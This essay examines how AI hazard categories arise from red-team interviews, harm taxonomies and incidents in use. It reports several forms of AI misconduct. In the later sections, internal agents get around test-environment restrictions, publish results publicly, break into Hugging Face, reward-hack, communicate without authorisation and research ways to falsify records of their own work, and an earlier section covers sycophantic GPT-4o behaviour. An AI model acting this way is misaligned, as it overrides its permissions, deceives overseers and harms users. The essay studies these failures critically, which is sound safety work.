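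This fits the pattern of many new techniques and few new categories, but it is only moderately strong evidence. Inie and colleagues didn't ask directly about harms, and a rare hazard could have disappeared when they grouped the answers. Some interviewees were also playing games whose goal was a known harm, such as getting a model to explain how to cook methamphetamine or to suggest cannibalism, so people can evidently work from a list of known harms even when nobody gives them one.

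The interviews did lead to two distinctions that, as far as Inie and colleagues knew, earlier taxonomies of language-model harms had left out. One is whether the user is trying to produce something harmful, and the other is whether the output affects the user or someone else. A rude reply in a private chat may not matter much to the person who deliberately provoked it, but it matters more when someone tricks a social media bot into insulting strangers.

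These distinctions are ways to sort harms, not new hazard categories, but they could help a red team notice gaps in its brief. For example, when one interviewee tested a counselling model by describing ordinary problems, it told him he should probably kill himself. A tester whose brief assumes a malicious user might never try that conversation.

### Lists that turn into scripts

Some of the people Ren and colleagues interviewed had very little opportunity to notice a harm that wasn't already listed. One worked on a system that automatically writes comments under social media posts. Each of the four people on his team monitored a different set of keywords, and they discussed only the keywords they had received.

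An outside expert on a Chinese government project had a list of four to five thousand sensitive terms that government agencies and monitoring firms had compiled. He wrote prompts to see whether the system would produce any of them. A manager also told the project's testers to use their imaginations, because the engineers would already have blocked any strategy described online.

By his account, he had to be original only in how he attacked, because the list already defined what counted as a bad result. Google DeepMind's STAR has the same limit.

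Ren and colleagues use this case to argue that taxonomies can turn from flexible guides into "rigid scripts". They think this happens partly because the defenders see the taxonomy in advance and strengthen the system against everything on it. The testers are then pressured to try something new instead of testing the known weaknesses thoroughly. This is plausible, but the expert's account is mainly about attack strategies, so it is only indirect evidence about categories of harm. The keyword lists are better evidence, though they may be less common at American AI companies than in China, where the government takes a close interest in what chatbots say.

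Datasets can also reinforce an existing taxonomy, though less visibly. One researcher considered his dataset representative because it had examples from every category in a published taxonomy, apparently the one by Weidinger and colleagues. By that standard, a dataset could omit a harm that the taxonomy omits and still count as representative.

Two other researchers in the same study worked with real conversations between people and models, but chose different ways to arrive at their categories. One set 22 categories before testing began, while the other read the conversations first and grouped them into six types of risk. Alvarado Garcia and colleagues note that the first approach may overlook unexpected harms and the second depends more on one researcher's judgement. They don't report whether any of the six types was new.

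### Where findings get lost

The interviews suggest that a new finding can get lost at almost every step on the way to becoming a category.

Red teamers may not keep proper records. Most of the people Inie and colleagues interviewed had no structured way of storing their prompts or the model's replies, though many thought they should. One described his notes as "a jumbled mess", and much of what the community knew was in screenshots scattered across the internet. The interviewees were mostly hobbyists in the first weeks of ChatGPT, and company teams probably keep better records now. But if the first person to notice a hazard saved only a screenshot, it may be impossible to show later that a red teamer found it.

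Large exercises, by contrast, produce too much material. One researcher who ran a competition with more than two million interactions said it wasn't feasible to hire people to read them all. Another used OpenAI's moderation tool to find adversarial prompts in a set of conversations, then kept only those whose replies the safety classifier Llama Guard marked as harmful. This saves a lot of work, but a harm that neither tool detects would be filtered out before anyone read it.

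Someone then has to agree that the behaviour is a harm. A product manager who worked on AI for schoolchildren told Ren and colleagues that his company usually calls subtly misleading content "not good" instead of "harmful". He wanted the red team to test for it anyway. If a company reserves the word "harmful" for worse things, such content could remain a collection of odd examples and never become a hazard category.

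Knowledge from outside the red team might help with this step. But Ren and colleagues found that testers rarely used research on users and gave vague answers when asked whom they were protecting. An exception was a tester whose team had surveyed users and found that elderly people were unlikely to trust the technology again after it gave them false information. That kind of harm is easier to find with a survey than with an attack, because it depends on what people do after the conversation ends. In the dataset study, none of the 22 interviewees had worked on red teaming with experts from outside computer science.

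Red teamers also need enough authority to get a finding accepted. On one project, six junior testers faced seventeen senior engineers defending the system. Another red team consisted of four part-time interns. On the fifth day of one exercise, a tester's boss hinted that the defenders ought to win, to avoid trouble later.

In one case, testers got weather prediction software to generate fabricated reports of disasters and found that they could reach its backend and pause its sensors. Managers at first thought the invented disasters might be useful for social media promotion, but later ordered the testers to stop. One tester said the defenders had no means of fixing the underlying flaw.

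Timing makes such conflicts more likely. Eleven interviewees described red teaming that began after developers had built the software, and four described it starting just before release. A new hazard category is harder to accommodate that late, since it may require a new policy, new tests and more training. A company that mainly wants to satisfy regulators also has little reason to add one. An engineer at an e-commerce company said her employer would aim to be "the second least" compliant in AI safety rather than the least.

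Researchers outside the companies face another obstacle, because they often depend on the companies for access. One PhD student's lab lost access to OpenAI's models after the company flagged the lab's red teaming as a breach of the terms of use.

Companies' safety frameworks contain almost no written commitments to act on red-team findings, and these accounts suggest that this reflects a real problem, at least in some workplaces. They also mean that testers may notice more new hazards than the system cards show. But the weather case involved misinformation and a security flaw, both well-known types of hazard. The interviews are good evidence that companies ignore or suppress findings, but much weaker evidence that those findings included a new category of harm.

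## Hazards first noticed in use or after incidents

A hazard can become a category even if every red teamer overlooks it, because people may run into it while using the model. Observed use is the main alternative to red teams and taxonomies as a source of categories, and it involves far more people than red teaming does. OpenAI had a little over 100 outside red teamers for GPT-4o, while 500 million people were using ChatGPT each week by April 2025.

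Accounts of how a hazard became known often conflate three events. Somebody describes the hazard, perhaps only as a prediction, somebody observes it in a system that people are using, and a developer adopts it by writing a rule, a test or a heading for it. These events can be decades apart, and the person who describes a hazard may have no connection to the company that adopts it.

### Medical spam and racist roleplay

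OpenAI's *Lessons learned on language model safety and misuse* (2022) describes what the company learned in roughly the first two years after it began giving developers and researchers access to GPT-3 in June 2020. Based on its own and outside research, OpenAI had expected people to generate misleading political content with GPT-3 and malware with Codex, its code-writing model. It designed its guidelines and misuse-detection systems around those expectations.

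OpenAI then caught hundreds of actors trying to misuse GPT-3 for a much wider range of purposes, such as spamming promotions for dubious medical products and roleplaying racist fantasies.

It is less clear whether these hazards were new to OpenAI. The company writes that it either hadn't anticipated such uses or hadn't expected them to be so common, but it doesn't say which examples belong to which group. Racist roleplay probably belongs to the second, since researchers were already testing language models for toxic text in 2020. Medical spam is a better candidate for the first, although spam for dubious pills existed long before language models. It resembles two risks on DeepMind's list, fraud and harmful medical misinformation, but DeepMind published that list eighteen months after OpenAI opened access, so OpenAI may have seen the spam first.

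The effect on OpenAI's tools is easier to trace than the effect on its rules. OpenAI changed its detection and response in light of the cases it found. It criticized academic benchmarks for leaving out some types of output associated with misuse, such as erotic content, and built its own classifiers for erotic content, hate speech, violence, harassment and self-harm. It admits that it was slow to deal with some misuse for which it had no clear rule and says it has become better at revising its policies, but it doesn't list the rules it added.

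Experience with GPT-3 in use also changed how OpenAI understood a hazard it had already expected, without adding a new category. Earlier influence operations had relied on people writing long misleading articles, so OpenAI capped the length of GPT-3's output. A pilot study then suggested that such caps had little effect on policy violations, and OpenAI came to believe that short posts amplifying misleading content might be the greater risk.

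By 2025, OpenAI's stated procedure included learning from use. In its *G7 Hiroshima AI Process (HAIP) Transparency Report* (2025), a voluntary disclosure dated 15 April, OpenAI says it uses incident reports to help identify risks and updates its evaluations in response to new patterns of misuse. On 25 April, it finished rolling out a model update with a fault that none of its launch evaluations tracked.

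### Sycophancy before the GPT-4o update

Sycophancy is a model's tendency to tell users what they want to hear. The AI researcher Ajeya Cotra warned in 2021 that training could turn models into "sycophants", which seek approval instead of doing what people really want. In December 2022, Perez and colleagues at Anthropic and elsewhere reported that larger language models were more likely to repeat a user's views back to them. OpenAI named the problem in a footnote to the GPT-4 system card in March 2023.

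Soon afterwards, in October 2023, Sharma and colleagues found sycophancy in five AI assistants, including models from OpenAI and Anthropic that the public was already using (*Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*).

By the spring of 2025, OpenAI had partly adopted sycophancy as a hazard category, because its Model Spec explicitly discouraged such behavior. But OpenAI did not require a test for sycophancy before launching a model.

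### What testers noticed in April 2025

OpenAI finished rolling out a new version of GPT-4o on 25 April 2025 and began withdrawing it three days later. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled anger and urged them to act on impulse.

OpenAI's first account, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, appeared on 29 April and attributes the problem to an excessive focus on short-term user feedback. In it, OpenAI promised better training, more user testing before release and broader evaluations, but didn't mention what its own testers had noticed. It disclosed that three days later in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025).

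Before the launch, experienced model designers talked to the new version in what OpenAI informally calls "vibe checks". According to OpenAI, some of them said the model's behaviour felt slightly off. None explicitly flagged sycophancy, although the company had been discussing that risk in GPT-4o for a while, and some were more worried about a change in tone and style. OpenAI's automated evaluations and its A/B tests, in which a small number of users tried the new version, generally looked good. OpenAI chose to go with those results over the testers' unease and launched the new version.

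OpenAI acknowledges that the testers were noticing a problem that its other measurements missed. But "slightly off" was too vague to be a hazard category or the basis for a rule or a test.

The episode is also mixed evidence that observing use reveals hazards. Users in the A/B tests apparently liked the model, as people often like flattery, so the tests gave a misleadingly good result. The update had also been trained partly on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which OpenAI thinks probably made the problem worse. User feedback and OpenAI's internal signals showed that something was wrong only after the full launch, over a weekend. A company that relies on satisfaction scores to find new hazards will have trouble detecting those that users enjoy.

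OpenAI may not have red-teamed this update, so it would be a mistake to treat the incident as a failed red-teaming campaign. OpenAI writes that it red-teams frontier models and risky new kinds of product, and it had regarded this update as fairly subtle. The vibe checks were a sanity check by people who knew how the model was supposed to behave and weren't trying to make it misbehave. The safety evaluations that could block a launch dealt mostly with harm by malicious users, a group that doesn't include someone who asks a chatbot whether to quit a job and gets enthusiastic approval.

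Afterwards, OpenAI began adding sycophancy evaluations to its launch process. It also committed to treating hallucination, deception, reliability and personality as possible reasons to block a release, even when the evidence was hard to quantify. It planned an optional trial phase for users who wanted to give feedback before a launch. By August, OpenAI was reporting in *Helping people when they need it most* (2025) that GPT-5 was less sycophantic.

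### Warnings about attachment and delusion

According to the May account, OpenAI also hadn't yet made its ongoing research on emotional reliance part of its launch process. Emotional reliance is when people come to depend on a chatbot at the expense of the rest of their lives.

Concern about emotional dependence on chatbots is much older than concern about sycophancy. Joseph Weizenbaum, who built the chatbot ELIZA in the 1960s, wrote in 1976 about how quickly people became emotionally involved with it. He was startled that brief exposure to such a simple program could induce delusional thinking in quite normal people. In 2022, Laestadius and colleagues described emotional dependence among users of the social chatbot Replika, using their posts in an online forum.

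OpenAI had raised the possibility of users becoming attached to GPT-4o in the model's 2024 system card, after testing its voice. In March 2025, OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab published studies of emotional use of ChatGPT, including a four-week trial with nearly 1,000 people. Participants who used ChatGPT more tended to report more loneliness and dependence, though this doesn't establish which caused which.

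Psychosis and mania have a shorter history as hazards of modern chatbots. In August 2023, the Danish psychiatrist Søren Dinesen Østergaard asked in *Schizophrenia Bulletin* whether generative AI chatbots would cause delusions in people prone to psychosis. He argued that chatting with one feels very much like talking to a person, even though the user knows it isn't a person, and that this contradiction might contribute to delusions. He was making a prediction and had no series of patients to report.

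Press reports of actual cases became prominent in 2025. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025), published in July, cites one of them as its reason for examining the sycophancy episode, a *New York Times* article by Kashmir Hill about people whose conversations with a chatbot had sent them "spiraling". A link between sycophancy and these cases is plausible, since a model that agrees with everything will also agree with a delusion.

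In *What we’re optimizing ChatGPT for* (2025), published on 4 August, OpenAI acknowledged instances in which GPT-4o "fell short in recognizing signs of delusion or emotional dependency", and called them rare. A column in Psychiatric Times (2025) later that month welcomed the admission with the word "finally", though its author remained sceptical of OpenAI's sincerity.

### What prompted the new tests

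eWeek's *OpenAI Introduces Mental Health Safeguards for ChatGPT* (2025) places the August changes after months of scrutiny and reports of users in emotional crisis. OpenAI's own explanation is similar. On 26 August, OpenAI wrote that it had meant to say more after its next major update, but that "recent heartbreaking cases" of people using ChatGPT during acute crises had persuaded it to publish sooner.

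In the same post, OpenAI says its first safeguards concentrated on acute self-harm. As an example of what they left out, it describes a user who hasn't slept for two nights, feels invincible and says they plan to drive around the clock. ChatGPT might not recognise this as dangerous, and could reinforce the idea by responding with curiosity.

Based on these sources, incidents are the most likely reason for the change, though not the only one. OpenAI was already working on better benchmarks for emotional distress when it launched GPT-5 in early August, and it could build on the earlier research. None of the posts credits a red team with raising either hazard.

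On 27 October 2025, OpenAI added emotional reliance and non-suicidal mental health emergencies, such as psychosis and mania, to its standard tests for future models (*Strengthening ChatGPT's responses in sensitive conversations*, 2025). The tests already covered suicide and self-harm.

OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) gives test results for two versions of ChatGPT's default model. OpenAI did not have these tests when it launched the August version, so it ran them on that version afterwards.

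| New test | Acceptable replies, 15 August version | Acceptable replies, 3 October version |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Emotional reliance | 50.7% | 97.6% |
| Mental health | 27.3% | 92.6% |

OpenAI built the tests around cases that its existing models were getting wrong, so the low August scores don't mean that ChatGPT mishandled most such conversations. The improvement is also partly a result of how the cases were chosen. But the scores indicate how much a launch process can miss when it has no test for a hazard.

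More than 170 clinicians helped with this work by writing ideal answers, rating replies and giving advice, but they don't seem to have chosen its subject. OpenAI says it began with psychosis and mania because these emergencies are relatively common and severe, and that the clinicians it consulted "validated our areas of focus". It used experts much as it had for GPT-4, to examine a danger it had already identified. Even with the categories settled, the clinicians agreed only 71–77% of the time on whether a reply was acceptable.

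In the terms used for the system cards, psychosis and mania are "other origin". Emotional reliance is harder to classify because red teamers had weakly confirmed it in 2024, but OpenAI didn't make it a standard test until fourteen months after the GPT-4o card, by which time users had been harmed or were at least in evident distress.

### Why users find what testers don't

OpenAI estimates that about 0.07% of ChatGPT's weekly users show possible signs of psychosis or mania, and about 0.15% may be unusually attached to the chatbot. The company warns that such conversations are hard to detect and that its estimates may change.

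A rate of 0.07% amounts to about 350,000 people among 500 million weekly users, but an average of only 0.07 people in a group of 100 red teamers. Red teamers can pretend to have mania, but only if they think of it first. Users who have mania can expose the hazard without anyone anticipating it.

OpenAI says its safeguards can weaken over long conversations, so that the model first points someone to a suicide hotline but, many messages later, gives an answer it shouldn't. A tester who tries only short conversations would be unlikely to see this.

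Hazards can also be missed in use, because someone has to notice the problem and tell the company, or the company's software has to detect it. OpenAI's detection in 2020 covered mainly the problems the company expected. A harm that matches no classifier and embarrasses the person who suffers it could go unreported for a long time. Emotional dependence is an example, because the people most affected may be the least inclined to complain.

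### Agents inside OpenAI in 2026

The agent incidents of 2026 count as observed use only in a loose sense, because the systems involved weren't public products. People saw the behaviour while OpenAI was using, training or evaluating models internally.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models*, published on 20 July 2026, describes an internal model designed to work alone for very long periods. During limited use by staff, the model did things that OpenAI's existing evaluations hadn't captured. In one case, it was instructed to report some results only on the company's internal chat. Earlier models had given up when they met the restrictions on the test environment, but this one got around them and published the results on a public website.

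OpenAI calls these failures novel, but they were newer to its tests than to the literature. Researchers had been writing about agents that exceed their authority since at least 2023. The model's greater persistence seems to have turned a rare lapse into something staff ran into at work. OpenAI paused access, wrote "incident-derived evaluations" based on the failures, and then restored limited access with closer monitoring.

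The break-in at Hugging Face was far larger. METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) found that about 1,200 agents, which OpenAI had meant to keep apart, exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. About 700 took part in the attack. METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, sent two of its staff and a contractor from Redwood Research to OpenAI's offices for a total of six days. One of the three, Ajeya Cotra, had warned about sycophants five years earlier. The investigators had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which METR describes as often unreliable.

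OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) names four patterns behind the agents' behaviour:

- reward hacking
- persistence on tasks that seem impossible
- unauthorised communication
- agents adopting goals from one another

Researchers had already described the first and third. The last is the most plausible candidate for something new, though it is probably better to call it a new version of a known problem. In one case, an agent hesitated over an action it thought might be unauthorised, then went ahead after another agent told it to. This is close to prompt injection, except that the instruction comes from another agent instead of a web page.

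OpenAI and METR also explain the behaviour differently. OpenAI emphasises agents' attempts to look up solutions, while METR concluded that the agents were mostly trying to find out how the exercise would be scored. Both accounts fit under "reward hacking", but they would lead to somewhat different tests. METR also found agents researching ways to falsify the records of their own work, which OpenAI doesn't list separately among its four patterns.

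OpenAI afterwards created an evaluation of how readily a model compromises the systems around it. It is also expanding training that rewards agents for stopping when a task is broken, distrusting unauthorised instructions and keeping to their permissions on long tasks. The need to reward stopping was fairly clear, because 93% of the tasks the agents discussed came from a group that no OpenAI model had ever solved.

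The incident may also have changed how OpenAI thinks about an existing category, cybersecurity. The cybersecurity section of the GPT-4 card was about help for human attackers. OpenAI's *Path to Astra*, published in September 2026, lists the model's own unauthorised actions as a separate route to cyber harm, one that needs no malicious user and can arise during development. OpenAI's safety overview for the same model reports tests for unauthorised transactions, data loss and excessive access in browsing and office work. The behaviour tested resembles the incidents, but OpenAI may have planned the tests before they happened.

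### The order of description, observation and adoption

| Hazard | Description | Observation | Adoption as a test by OpenAI |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Sycophancy | Cotra, 2021 | Sharma and colleagues, 2023 | After the April 2025 update |
| Emotional reliance | Weizenbaum, 1976 | Laestadius and colleagues, 2022 | October 2025 |
| Psychosis or mania | Østergaard, 2023 | Press reports, 2025 | October 2025 |
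| Unrequested contact between agents | Hammond and colleagues, 2025 | Inside OpenAI, May 2026 | After the July 2026 break-in |

The dates for description and observation are the latest possible ones, since someone may have written about or seen any of these hazards earlier.

In all four rows, somebody described the hazard before OpenAI saw the incident that led to a test. Observed use is therefore a weaker alternative to taxonomies than it first appears, at least as a source of ideas. It mainly made known hazards urgent. Four well-publicised cases can't establish a general rule, and people are more likely to look for earlier predictions of an incident once it is famous.

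The descriptions also differ in how useful they would have been to testers. A tester in 2024 could have learned what to check in ChatGPT from Østergaard's article, which names the vulnerable group and suggests what might go wrong, but not from Weizenbaum's remark.

### Whether an incident marks a miss

A defender of red teaming could argue that incidents are not a rival source of hazard categories, because red teaming exists to prevent incidents and a category added after one reflects something the red team missed. OpenAI uses the word "missed" in the title of its second account of sycophancy. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* (2026) reports that the company missed or failed to act on several signs that its models were breaking out of their test environments.

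The word is fair, but in both cases most of the blame lies outside any red team. OpenAI knew about sycophancy, had a rule against it and overrode the testers who felt uneasy. Before the Hugging Face break-in, an internal team noticed agents leaving each other messages and reaching the internet in late May. According to OpenAI, the leaders who dealt with a related security problem on 5 July didn't know how significant those observations were. A better red team would have been of limited use when the company wasn't passing on what its own staff had seen. OpenAI also had monitoring software that it wasn't running on those evaluations. It estimates that the software's current version would have alerted staff more than a day before the agents got into Hugging Face.

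Psychosis is a harder case. OpenAI can reasonably argue that the way people use ChatGPT changed, since it says they turned to it for deeply personal advice much less a year earlier. Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, explains why this keeps happening. Engineers certify an aircraft design for specified conditions, but developers release general-purpose models for almost any use, so fully assessing their risks is intractable. It is hard to say which conversations a red team should have tried if nobody has defined what the chatbot is for.

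That excuse is only partly convincing. Østergaard had published his warning two years before OpenAI acted, and a psychiatrist could have played a deluded patient in an afternoon. The fault seems to lie in the red-teaming brief, which didn't call for the right person or include the right question.

Incidents also don't show how often red teams miss hazards, because a hazard that a red team finds and the developer fixes before launch causes no incident. A sample drawn from incidents will therefore contain only misses, whereas a company's favourite examples will be mostly successes.

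Khlaaf would place the miss earlier in the process. Safety engineers assess risk by starting from hazards rather than accidents, partly because the link between a particular failure and an accident is often unclear. In her view, AI red teaming can expose unknown ways a system can fail, but it belongs inside a wider analysis of the harm a system could do even when it works as intended. A thumbs-up signal that rewarded flattery, for example, was working more or less as intended.

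Building categories from accidents also tends to prepare a company for a repeat of the last accident. After the July break-in, OpenAI had good reason to test whether agents use hidden message boards, but it cautions that future incidents may not resemble this one.
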